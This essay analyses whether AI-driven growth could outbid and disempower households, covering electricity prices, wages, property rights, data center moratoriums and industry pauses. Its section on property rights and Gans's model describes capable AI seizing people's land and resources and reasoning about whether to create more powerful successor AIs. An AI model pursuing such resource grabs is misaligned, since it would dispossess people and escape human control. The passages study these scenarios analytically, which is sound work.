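Binder thinks the missing part is mostly intelligence. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. So the hardware can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it, and an AI able to do every remote job could presumably learn to operate it. This argument is reasonable for particular machines doing particular jobs, but weaker for a whole economy. Companies used remote control mainly where people couldn't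 go, and paid for machines built for the purpose. A construction site needs robots that can do hundreds of different jobs, keep working despite mud and broken parts, and rarely need a person's help.

Growth can speed up before machines do every job. Binder points out that if people had to do only one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But this assumes that all of them can do the remaining task. If a twentieth of workers already did it and only a tenth could do it at all, production could at most double. The remaining tasks would probably be difficult, since the easy ones would be automated first.

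History suggests that the tasks machines can't do matter a great deal. The economists Jones and Tonetti studied growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labor and capital don't explain. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of this productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Tasks that machines couldn't do were "weak links" that held back the rest. The finding also implies that automating the last few tasks could have a very large effect.

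### Diminishing returns

The Foundation for American Innovation has a more general objection to predictions of explosive growth, which it defines as world GDP growing 30% a year. It argues that the models behind these predictions assume ten times as much capital will always produce ten times as much output. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace.

In the one-good example, how long fast growth lasts depends on how sharply returns diminish. Suppose output is 0.9*K*^α instead of 0.9*K*, where α = 1 means returns don't diminish. If α is 0.9, the economy still doubles every two years after it has grown a thousandfold. If α is 0.7, growth slows to that rate after a tenfold expansion and stops at about 1,500 times the original size. Even then, the first tenfold expansion takes only about four and a half years.

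The think tank's evidence for diminishing returns applies only partly to this kind of growth. One example is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each extra worker worth very little. But employers there added workers much faster than everything else, while in Binder's calculation robots, factories, mines and power plants all grow together. Returns would then diminish because of things nobody can copy, such as land and rich ores. The think tank also cites research showing that scientists' productivity halves every 13 years. This means new inventions are getting harder to find, but Binder's calculation requires none after full automation.

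Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. GDP values goods at the prices people pay, so a good that became as plentiful as sand would add very little to it. Binder counts physical output instead. Both sides could be right if factories doubled every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Physical output matters more for the company argument, because a factory uses the same amount of land and electricity however cheap its products become.

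The objection about institutions is harder to answer. The Foundation for American Innovation says that today's institutions couldn't support such rapid growth and that getting around them would mean violating property rights on a massive scale. Part 3 of Binder's series assumes that permits take no time, whereas a new power line can now take five years. But governments would have to refuse permits to prevent an industrial explosion, because delays alone wouldn't stop the growth. In the one-good example, a five-year wait for every new machine lengthens the doubling time to a little over three years.

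### The limit set by heat

Physical limits would end the growth even if governments were willing to let it continue. Almost all the energy people use turns into heat, which *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) describes as an inevitable consequence of converting energy. People now use about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts), or about 0.035 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with about 240 watts per square meter of absorbed sunlight.

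The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses this to calculate how warm the planet would become. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, and its average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry releases another *P* terawatts, the temperature in kelvin becomes

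288 × (1 + *P*/121,500)^(1/4).

The table applies the formula to multiples of today's 18 terawatts, with energy use doubling every 14 months (full reinvestment) or every 26 months (when people also consume).

| Energy use (today = 1) | Warming from waste heat | Years at 14 months per doubling | Years at 26 months per doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1°C | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 1°C | 8 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10°C | 12 | 22 |
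| 12,200 | 85°C (oceans boil) | 16 | 29 |

The formula understates the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. The year counts leave out the slow start, while the economy changes its mix of goods. Naudé assumes that the economy grows 35% a year and energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, which would boil the oceans in about 30 years. People would be in serious danger long before that. Greater efficiency would delay this only briefly. If industry needed a tenth of the energy for the same output, it would reach the level in each row about four years later at the faster rate.

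Solar power would add much less heat, because panels collect sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway, but it would need a lot of space. Davidson and Hadshar consider an industry that uses 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 550 times as much energy as people use today. If panels turned a quarter of the light into electricity, they would have to cover at least a fifth of the planet's surface, an area equal to more than two thirds of its land.

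## When AI and people need the same resources

The fifth premise begins with the claim that people lose out when AI takes a growing share of resources. So far, the effect on most American households has been small. Data centers may even have lowered some electricity bills, although people in and around New Jersey have paid noticeably more. The greater danger is that AI could later make land and energy more expensive while making human work less valuable.

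### How a household could be outbid

In a market, a resource that buyers can't share goes to whoever will pay the most. The amount people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the resource, so a family that needs heating in January can be outbid if it can't afford to pay more.

A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $150 each pays $1,500. If AI companies can pay $600 per megawatt-hour and still make a profit, power plants will sell to them unless the household pays $600 too. Its bill could then rise to $6,000, unless the supply of electricity grows. The household may still manage if its income grows. On an income of $60,000, the bill would rise from 2.5% of income to 10%, but it would stay at 2.5% if the household's income rose to $240,000.

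A price of $600 per megawatt-hour is plausible. At the 23% yearly return calculated earlier for Google's mix of equipment, a 1-gigawatt data center that costs $40 billion must earn $9.2 billion a year beyond its running costs, or about $1,050 for each megawatt-hour it uses. The owner of a center that earned this much would rather pay $600 for electricity than switch the center off.

AI companies could push the price that high without buying most of the electricity, because people cut their use very little when the price rises. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites estimates that a 10% price rise reduces use by only about 1% in the short run. If the same pattern held for much larger increases, quadrupling the price would lead the household to use 13% less electricity and pay about $5,200. With a fixed supply, AI companies could therefore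 drive the price to $600 by buying just 13% of the electricity households use now. Over several years people would respond more, for example by insulating their homes.

### What has happened to electricity bills

The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. Every winning plant receives the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the cost of all the capacity PJM buys. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, puts the price at $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. In the latest auction, for the year starting in June 2028, the price was $325.

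PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion cost and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions, Utility Dive reported. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, of which about $6.2 billion was for centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If the forecasts prove too high, customers will have paid to keep power plants on standby for data centers that never opened.

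If the household in the example draws twice its average power at the busiest hour, it needs about 2.3 kilowatts of capacity, which costs $270 a year at the latest price. Data centers account for 38% of that, or roughly $100. At the 2024 price, the same capacity would have cost $24. This calculation assumes that the household pays the full auction price, but many don't, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. For this reason, PJM cautions that $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers, Power Magazine reported.

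New Jersey's customers are fully exposed to the auctions, and their average bills rose by 17–20% in 2025. On a $1,500 bill, that would be $255–300, of which the jump in the capacity price could explain about $200. PJM agreed to cap the price after Pennsylvania's governor challenged its rising costs. Without the cap, the latest auction price would have reached $554.72, according to Techstrong.it, and the household's capacity would have cost about $460 instead of $270.

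Nationally, data centers may have made electricity cheaper. Watten and colleagues estimate that they lowered residential rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024, or $90 on a $1,500 bill. This is possible because much of a grid's cost is fixed. If a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and sells a million megawatt-hours, the lines cost $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year and adds $10 million to the yearly spending on lines, the cost falls to $88 per megawatt-hour.

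States with more data centers might have had cheaper electricity anyway, since companies prefer to build where power is cheap. To get around this, Watten and two colleagues used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more miles in the plan attracted more data centers. This method works only if the plan has no other connection with recent electricity prices, and the plan predicts where data centers are only fairly weakly. They wrote the paper for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities, which profit when data centers buy more electricity.

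Other estimates are closer to zero. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect, with one estimate of 35 cents more a month and another of $2 less. A study of 385 data centers by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that those added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). That is $17 a year for the household, and about 4% of the price increase over the period. Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour. An MIT working paper estimates that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1%, or about $30 a year, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

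Average figures don't show who pays for data center growth. Cornell researchers estimate that this growth led to $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025 and that data centers paid only 38% of that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share.

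These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a data center lowers bills where the grid has spare capacity and raises them where it doesn't. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that the largest rate increases came where electricity use had fallen, and that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found much the same except in PJM. The period also matters, because residential prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and that larger AI data centers may not have the same effect as the ones they studied.

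Texas could be the next place where electricity bills rise. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate that households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. If the increase lasted all year, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours would pay $164 more. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices rather than new power lines, so most of it would remain even if data centers paid for every line. Building gas plants beside the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents but cause more local pollution.

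### Memory chips and water

AI companies have outbid ordinary buyers more decisively for memory chips than for electricity. A laptop with $60 of memory would cost $54 more if its maker passed on all of the recent 90% rise in memory prices. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. New factories should eventually ease the shortage, and people can keep an old laptop for another year, but they can't wait several years for food or heating.

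Data centers' water use matters mainly in particular towns. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons this way in 2023, less than the country's public water systems withdraw in half a day. But in 2021, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon.

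Companies are less likely to bid up the price of water, because most utilities charge what it costs to deliver. A shortage is more likely to lead to a ban on watering lawns or a falling water table, which can leave nearby wells dry. Companies can use sealed cooling systems that evaporate almost no water, but these often need more electricity.

### When wages don't cover the cost of living

No increase in electricity bills so far comes close to the $4,500 in the example, and most people still have jobs that help them pay their bills. The argument for absolute disempowerment depends on this changing. People could then be outbid for necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. For example, a food distributor could close its warehouse because it has too few customers left to cover its costs, and even people with some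 money would then struggle to buy food. At the same time, entertainment could become extremely cheap because producing it takes mostly thought.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek compares this future with the world before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce and labor was plentiful. He treats output in that period as depending on technology, land and labor. When harvests improved, the population grew, and each extra worker on the same land added less food than the last. Wages fell until they barely kept people alive. Industrialization ended this because machines and factories multiplied faster than workers. Labor became the scarce input, and output in rich countries rose about 20-fold.

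Once AI and robots can do any job, the supply of labor becomes *L* + *M*, where *L* is human workers and *M* is machines. Companies can build more machines whenever it is profitable, so labor is plentiful again, and a person can't earn more than a machine costs for the same work. If a machine cost $3 an hour, a person would earn $6,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, and the household in the example would spend all of it on electricity. Korinek expects computers, robots and human labor to become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, because the supply of land and raw materials is much harder to increase.

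Wages needn't fall this far if some tasks are still done only by people. Customers may go on preferring human therapists, athletes and priests, for example, though not everyone can make a living that way. In one of Korinek's scenarios, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but they recover as companies build more equipment that still needs human workers. In his scenario of full automation within 20 years, wages rise at first and collapse before machines can do everything, so rising wages in the next few years would be weak evidence that they will stay high.

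A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a robot can bake 100 loaves or assemble 100 circuit boards in a day, while a person can bake four loaves or assemble one board. For each loaf baked, the robot's owner gives up one board, but the person gives up only a quarter of a board. If they trade at half a board per loaf, the person can bake four loaves and exchange them for two boards, twice as many as the person could assemble in that time. The robot's owner gets four loaves for two boards instead of giving up four boards to bake them.

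Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the person earns enough to live on. The person still earns at most the value of four loaves a day, which isn't enough if a day's food, rent and heating cost as much as five. The person also needs an oven, and if ovens are scarce, their owners will rent them to the robot, which bakes 25 times as much bread in a day.

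Korinek gives the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage over people before and after the combustion engine. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse that earned less than its feed cost wasn't worth keeping, even though it could still pull a plow.

### Owning what AI needs

Unlike horses, people can own land and shares. When the household's bill rises by $4,500, the money goes to whoever owns the power plants. If the household owned enough of a power plant to produce its 10 megawatt-hours, the extra income would cover the extra cost. If it owned a little more, it would come out ahead, because AI companies would pay it $600 per megawatt-hour for electricity that used to sell for $150. A family that owns its home is similarly protected when data centers drive up the price of land.

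Most people own far less than this. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Higher rents could therefore fully compensate the average household while leaving most households worse off. People in countries that own few AI companies or data centers would have even less protection.

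Governments could tax the income and distribute the revenue. Korinek argues that a small part of the growth would be enough to compensate workers. In his scenario of full automation within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year, which would increase output tenfold in about 14 years. If a country's output per person rose from $80,000 to $800,000, paying out 5% of the new output would give each person $40,000 a year. The household could pay its $6,000 electricity bill from that even if nobody in it had a job.

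Governments' choice of what to tax would matter a great deal. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become abundant while chips, robots and other equipment remain scarce, so most income would eventually go to the owners of equipment. A tax on each token AI models process might raise money at first but very little later. They favor taxing capital to pay for a basic income, or giving everyone a share in companies' capital that they can't sell. The share would grow with the economy, but a basic income fixed in dollars would become nearly worthless if growth were fast. Both policies would work better if countries cooperated, because owners could otherwise move their equipment abroad.

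Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount available. But natural resources have so far earned less than 5% of all income. A land tax would raise much more if AI made land as valuable as Korinek expects, which is also when people would most need the money.

Supply can also expand. At $600 a megawatt-hour, almost any kind of power plant would be profitable, and companies would build more until the price fell. But this can be slow. After several auctions with high prices, PJM's latest one brought in only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation, according to PJM, out of about 140,000 megawatts on offer. Lahvis and colleagues blame permits, equipment shortages and the auction itself, which guarantees a price for only one year. Investors won't build a plant that lasts 30 years because of one year of high prices, especially if the data centers may never open. Higher prices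 should bring more electricity over a decade or two. They can't create more land, although taller buildings can make better use of it.

### Property rights beside a machine economy

Ownership and taxes protect people only while everyone obeys the law. Growiec and colleagues consider a machine economy, in which AI systems control their own companies and equipment, alongside a human one. Both sides could respect each other's property, and people could become more equal among themselves, but the machine economy would grow faster. If the two started out the same size, and the machine economy grew by 18% a year and the human economy by 2%, the human economy would be 1.8 times its original size after 30 years but make up only about 1% of the total.

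People would still own much of the land, energy and minerals that the machine economy needed. AI could buy these resources, and the sellers might become very rich. Growiec and colleagues doubt that it would have to pay for them. They write that the two economies could come into conflict over resources on a finite planet, and that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and take everything. The AI would then decide what income people received, which could be nothing.

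This could happen, but Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how likely it is. AI systems that traded with one another would need property rights too, and seizing people's land might make these systems distrust one another. But they could agree to respect one another's property and not people's. European settlers in North America kept elaborate property laws among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. On the other hand, small countries such as Luxembourg keep their wealth beside much stronger neighbors, partly because other countries would object if someone took it.

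### Why an AI might not take everything

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) models a world without property rights, where the stronger can take whatever they want from the weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them, even if its goal is as harmless as making paperclips.

The AI starts out weak, however, and has to spend resources to become stronger. Imagine ten groups of people who each own 10 units. The AI can overpower the weakest group without spending anything, and each stronger group requires 1 unit more than the last. The strongest requires 9 units, less than the 10 that group owns, so the AI takes everything and has 55 units left after what it spent. If each group instead requires 3 units more than the last, the fifth requires 12, so the AI stops after four groups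 and leaves the other six alone.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating another AI that specializes in the task. A paperclip AI that wants more power has to create a second AI whose goal is to gain power. The second AI will be stronger and want different things, so it may take the first one's resources as well. The paperclip AI faces the same problem that people faced when they created it, so it decides not to create the second AI. It may still create AIs that do research, because they can't overpower it.

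Gans's argument depends on whether an AI needs to create a separate AI to become more powerful. It could instead buy more chips and run more copies of itself, or hire people to do what it can't. Copies would probably share its goals, at least at first. Gans accepts that an AI that keeps its goals as it improves would go on to take everything, and he doesn't claim to know which kind of AI is more likely. A very capable AI might also find a way to control the AIs it creates, even if people never do.

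Gans's model doesn't let people form alliances, but police forces and armies exist because many weak people can overpower a strong one together. Including alliances would make it harder for an AI to take everything. Competition has the opposite effect, because if a cautious AI declined to create a more powerful one, a rival company could still build it to win customers, as could a less cautious AI.

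Even if every AI held back, AI could still leave some people worse off. Gans argues that an AI without power over others can get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence can't harm people. His conclusion holds for the people who trade with it, since they could refuse. But when a power plant sells its electricity to an AI company for $600, a nearby household has to match that price even though it had no part in the deal.

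## Laws, voters and voluntary restraint

The fifth premise also requires that nobody deliberately stops companies in time. American voters and local officials tried to stop them in 2026, but their bans have delayed few projects, because most developers already had what they needed or could wait out the ban. A pause by a single AI company does even less. A rule that bound every company could greatly slow growth, but no major government limits total computing power.

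### Bans and ballots

By October 2026, local governments in the United States had passed more than 300 moratoriums (temporary bans) on building data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most of them as pauses that give officials time to write rules. Some last longer, such as the ban through 2031 that Independence County, Arkansas, passed to protect its water supply, although nobody had proposed a data center there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued the first statewide moratorium, which covers new hyperscale data centers.

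Voters have been even more hostile. By the day after the November midterms, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Forty-one of the votes took place on election day, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Towns already worried about a data center are the most likely to hold such a vote, so the results probably overstate hostility nationwide. But a Gallup survey in March found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Some of these opponents might accept a data center in another state, and many use AI that runs in data centers elsewhere.

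The issue's effect on election results is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and candidates who had promised a pause won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. However, Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had already imposed a pause. Before the midterms, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently affects the result.

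### Why so few projects stop

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts about chips and data centers, checked the affected projects one by one. In October it counted about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with moratoriums, but expected delays at only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

Many data center bans cover places where no data center is planned. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply. Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications to build one. Bans like these are the easiest to pass because no developer, landowner or construction union stands to lose a project.

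Other bans start too late or end too soon to stop a project. A county that stops rezoning land can't block a developer whose land it rezoned last year. A six-month moratorium doesn't delay a project that won't need its next local permit for ten months. Memphis passed a 135-day pause in October 2026, two years after xAI started running Colossus there.

The audit covers moratoriums in places where developers have plans, so it misses projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition. It also excludes the statewide freeze on environmental permits in Texas. It measures delays to buildings, which reduce the amount of AI computing only if buildings are the bottleneck. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis's forecast for next year, suggests that the shortage could move to chips. In that case, a company that lost one site would install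 the same chips at another.

Higher estimates of the disruption mostly reflect causes other than local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a February estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. That figure includes projects delayed by shortages of power and equipment as well as by local opposition. SemiAnalysis objected to similar claims about the United States in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) and urged forecasters to check each project's filings instead.

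Headlines in September valued disrupted American projects at $68 billion, using Data Center Watch's figures. That may not be much worse than 2.3 gigawatts. At the illustrative $40 billion per gigawatt used earlier, $68 billion would pay for 1.7 gigawatts of fully equipped data centers. If the developers' figures include only the buildings and power equipment, which make up about 35% of the full cost, it would pay for about 5 gigawatts.

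SemiAnalysis could still be too optimistic about how fast companies will build. It forecasts 50 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide in 2027 and 62 in the United States in 2028, which together come close to the 120 gigawatts that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would open in 2027. If he is right, many projects that no moratorium blocks will be late for other reasons, and 2.3 gigawatts will be about 9% of the world's new capacity instead of about 5%.

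### The Texas pause

Texas is the one place where a ban threatened a large part of the industry. Governor Abbott signed a law in 2015 giving large data centers a 20-year exemption from sales tax, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, rural voters were angry about the projects and he was running for reelection. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited them. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about 2% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year. KERA News reported that the order didn't cover many other projects (*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026).

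A developer could avoid the grid by building its own gas plant, as xAI did in Memphis. But on September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Gas plants need air permits, so the second order closed much of the gap left by the first. But in October two advocacy groups noticed that the regulator's automated system was still approving construction permits. The regulator suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper.

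Abbott lost on November 3, and by November 16 the regulator was issuing permits again. One of the first went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a data center that SpaceX wants to build at its Texas launch site. The governor's office had told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects would affect communities, but ERCOT won't report its findings until December 10, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

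The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised to pause new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. New laws generally wouldn't take effect until September 1, so her pause could last more than seven months. Developers have about nine weeks between the two pauses to get as many permits as they can.

Her moratorium would matter most for data centers due in 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that in the 20 biggest states, about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, but most of the capacity due in 2028 isn't. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 62 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Even if all of Texas's share slipped into 2029, the United States would still add about 44 gigawatts in 2028, more than in 2027. If candidates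 for governor who wanted a pause had won in every state where they ran, and each of those states had lost a full year, about 30 gigawatts would have slipped, leaving 32. So a ban in one large state would slow the growth in annual additions, but simultaneous bans in several could make additions fall for a year.

Most bans are supposed to end once officials have written new rules, and many of the rules under discussion set conditions a rich company can meet, such as paying for grid upgrades, using less water or contributing to residents' electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about candidates who want only such conditions, because they change the price of a project but still allow it to be approved.

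### The federal permitting law

While towns were passing bans, Congress passed a law to make building easier. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. It limits the scope and length of environmental reviews and restricts lawsuits over permits, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that opponents of an energy project will have 150 days to sue, down from five years. The law also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines, which could shorten the wait for a grid connection.

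Critics say it weakens environmental protection and reduces the role of Native American tribes in reviews of historic sites. Business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported it. Renewable energy companies wanted its protection for permits the government had already issued, because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects.

None of the provisions Geman lists overrides a county's decision about its own land, so local moratoriums can continue. But the law could make voters less keen on them, because it includes provisions meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and electricity bills are one of the main complaints about the industry. The law could therefore speed up construction by removing a reason to object, as well as by shortening reviews. Federal agencies still have to decide how much the companies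 pay, and Geman expects new lobbying over the amount.

### Rivalry between governments

Trump presented the law as a way to compete with China, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026). Governments that fear falling behind have the same reason to build as companies do, and they can also try to hold their rivals back.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in data centers abroad. To restrict this, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this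 access completely.

These controls limit one country's share of computing power, but not necessarily the total. When factories sell every chip they can make, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company goes to someone else. Suppose the world makes 100 chips and China would have bought 20. After a ban, other countries buy all 100. If China then subsidizes its own factories to make 10 more, the world has 110. Controls could still reduce the total if they made Chinese production much less efficient, or if the lost sales discouraged Western suppliers from expanding.

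Governments also subsidize their own industries. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage domestic chip production. China directs new data centers to western provinces with more land and cheaper power, and sets efficiency targets for them. It has much more control than the United States over where companies build, but it has used this power to make the industry's growth more orderly. The European Union requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use. In 2025 it also announced a plan to at least triple its data center capacity within five to seven years.

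Smaller countries have tried limiting data centers. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and began allowing a few efficient ones in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. Singapore stayed rich, but this is weak evidence against Christiano's prediction that countries slowing AI down will fall behind, because Singaporean companies could use the computers in Johor. A large country would find it harder to rely on a neighbor's computers, especially for its army.

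### When one company slows down

Some of the people building advanced AI want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked a government because none of their employers could pace development alone.

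In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

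In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because rivals keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have built a dangerous AI on day 400 and a rival on day 403. If only Anthropic loses 42 days, the rival gets there first, and dangerous AI arrives three days later than it would have. If the rival was going to be first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date. If both wait 42 days, dangerous AI arrives 42 days later. Anthropic is also continuing smaller experiments, so it may make up some of the lost time.

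The delay does even less to slow resource accumulation. Anthropic has committed to pay for its computing whether or not it is training a new model, so it will probably use the machines to serve customers or do other research. None of its voluntary measures limits how many chips or how much electricity it buys.

Anthropic's delay is more useful as a test of the first premise, that companies lose ground by holding back. The typical leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share in twelve weeks. If Anthropic lost revenue share that fast, it would lose about 29% of its share during a six-week delay. Its large customers probably switch more slowly. If hardly any of them leave, other boards will have less reason to think a short delay would do their companies serious harm.

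### Why rivals can't simply agree

If companies paused together, none would lose its lead to a rival three days behind, but their agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. Executives who make such a deal can go to prison.

Safety is a weak defense for an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that engineers who bid too low would design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because a company can't defend itself under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition is harmful. By the same reasoning, AI companies that agreed to release fewer models couldn't defend themselves by saying that competition between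 them was dangerous. An agreement to run the same safety tests would have a better chance in court, because its purpose is to make the product safer and any delay is a side effect.

Legal suspicion of a pause is reasonable because a pause could both protect the public and raise the companies' profits, and a court would struggle to tell which the executives wanted.

Companies can legally coordinate a pause despite competition law, but only if a government is involved. They can lobby together for a law, because the Sherman Act doesn't forbid asking Congress for one. If that law makes every company wait 60 days, the companies haven't made an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who join a defense against antitrust claims. The government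 used it during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a pause arranged by companies alone, but it gives a government that wants a pause little reason not to act.

### Rules for every company

The table compares rules that could bind all the companies in a country, or in many countries.

| Rule | What it would limit | Who could evade it | Does it exist? |
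|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | The computing used to train one model | Developers with more efficient methods | No, but some laws impose duties above a threshold |
| Cap on total computing | Chips or data center power | Companies that build abroad, smugglers | Only as temporary local or state bans on new buildings |
| Tax on computing | How much computing is worth buying | Companies that build abroad | Not as a general tax; many US states give tax breaks instead |
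| Licensing | Which models companies may train or release | Foreign developers, users of downloaded models | China reviews public chatbots before launch |
| International agreement | Any of these, across borders | Countries that don't sign or that cheat | No binding limit on computing |

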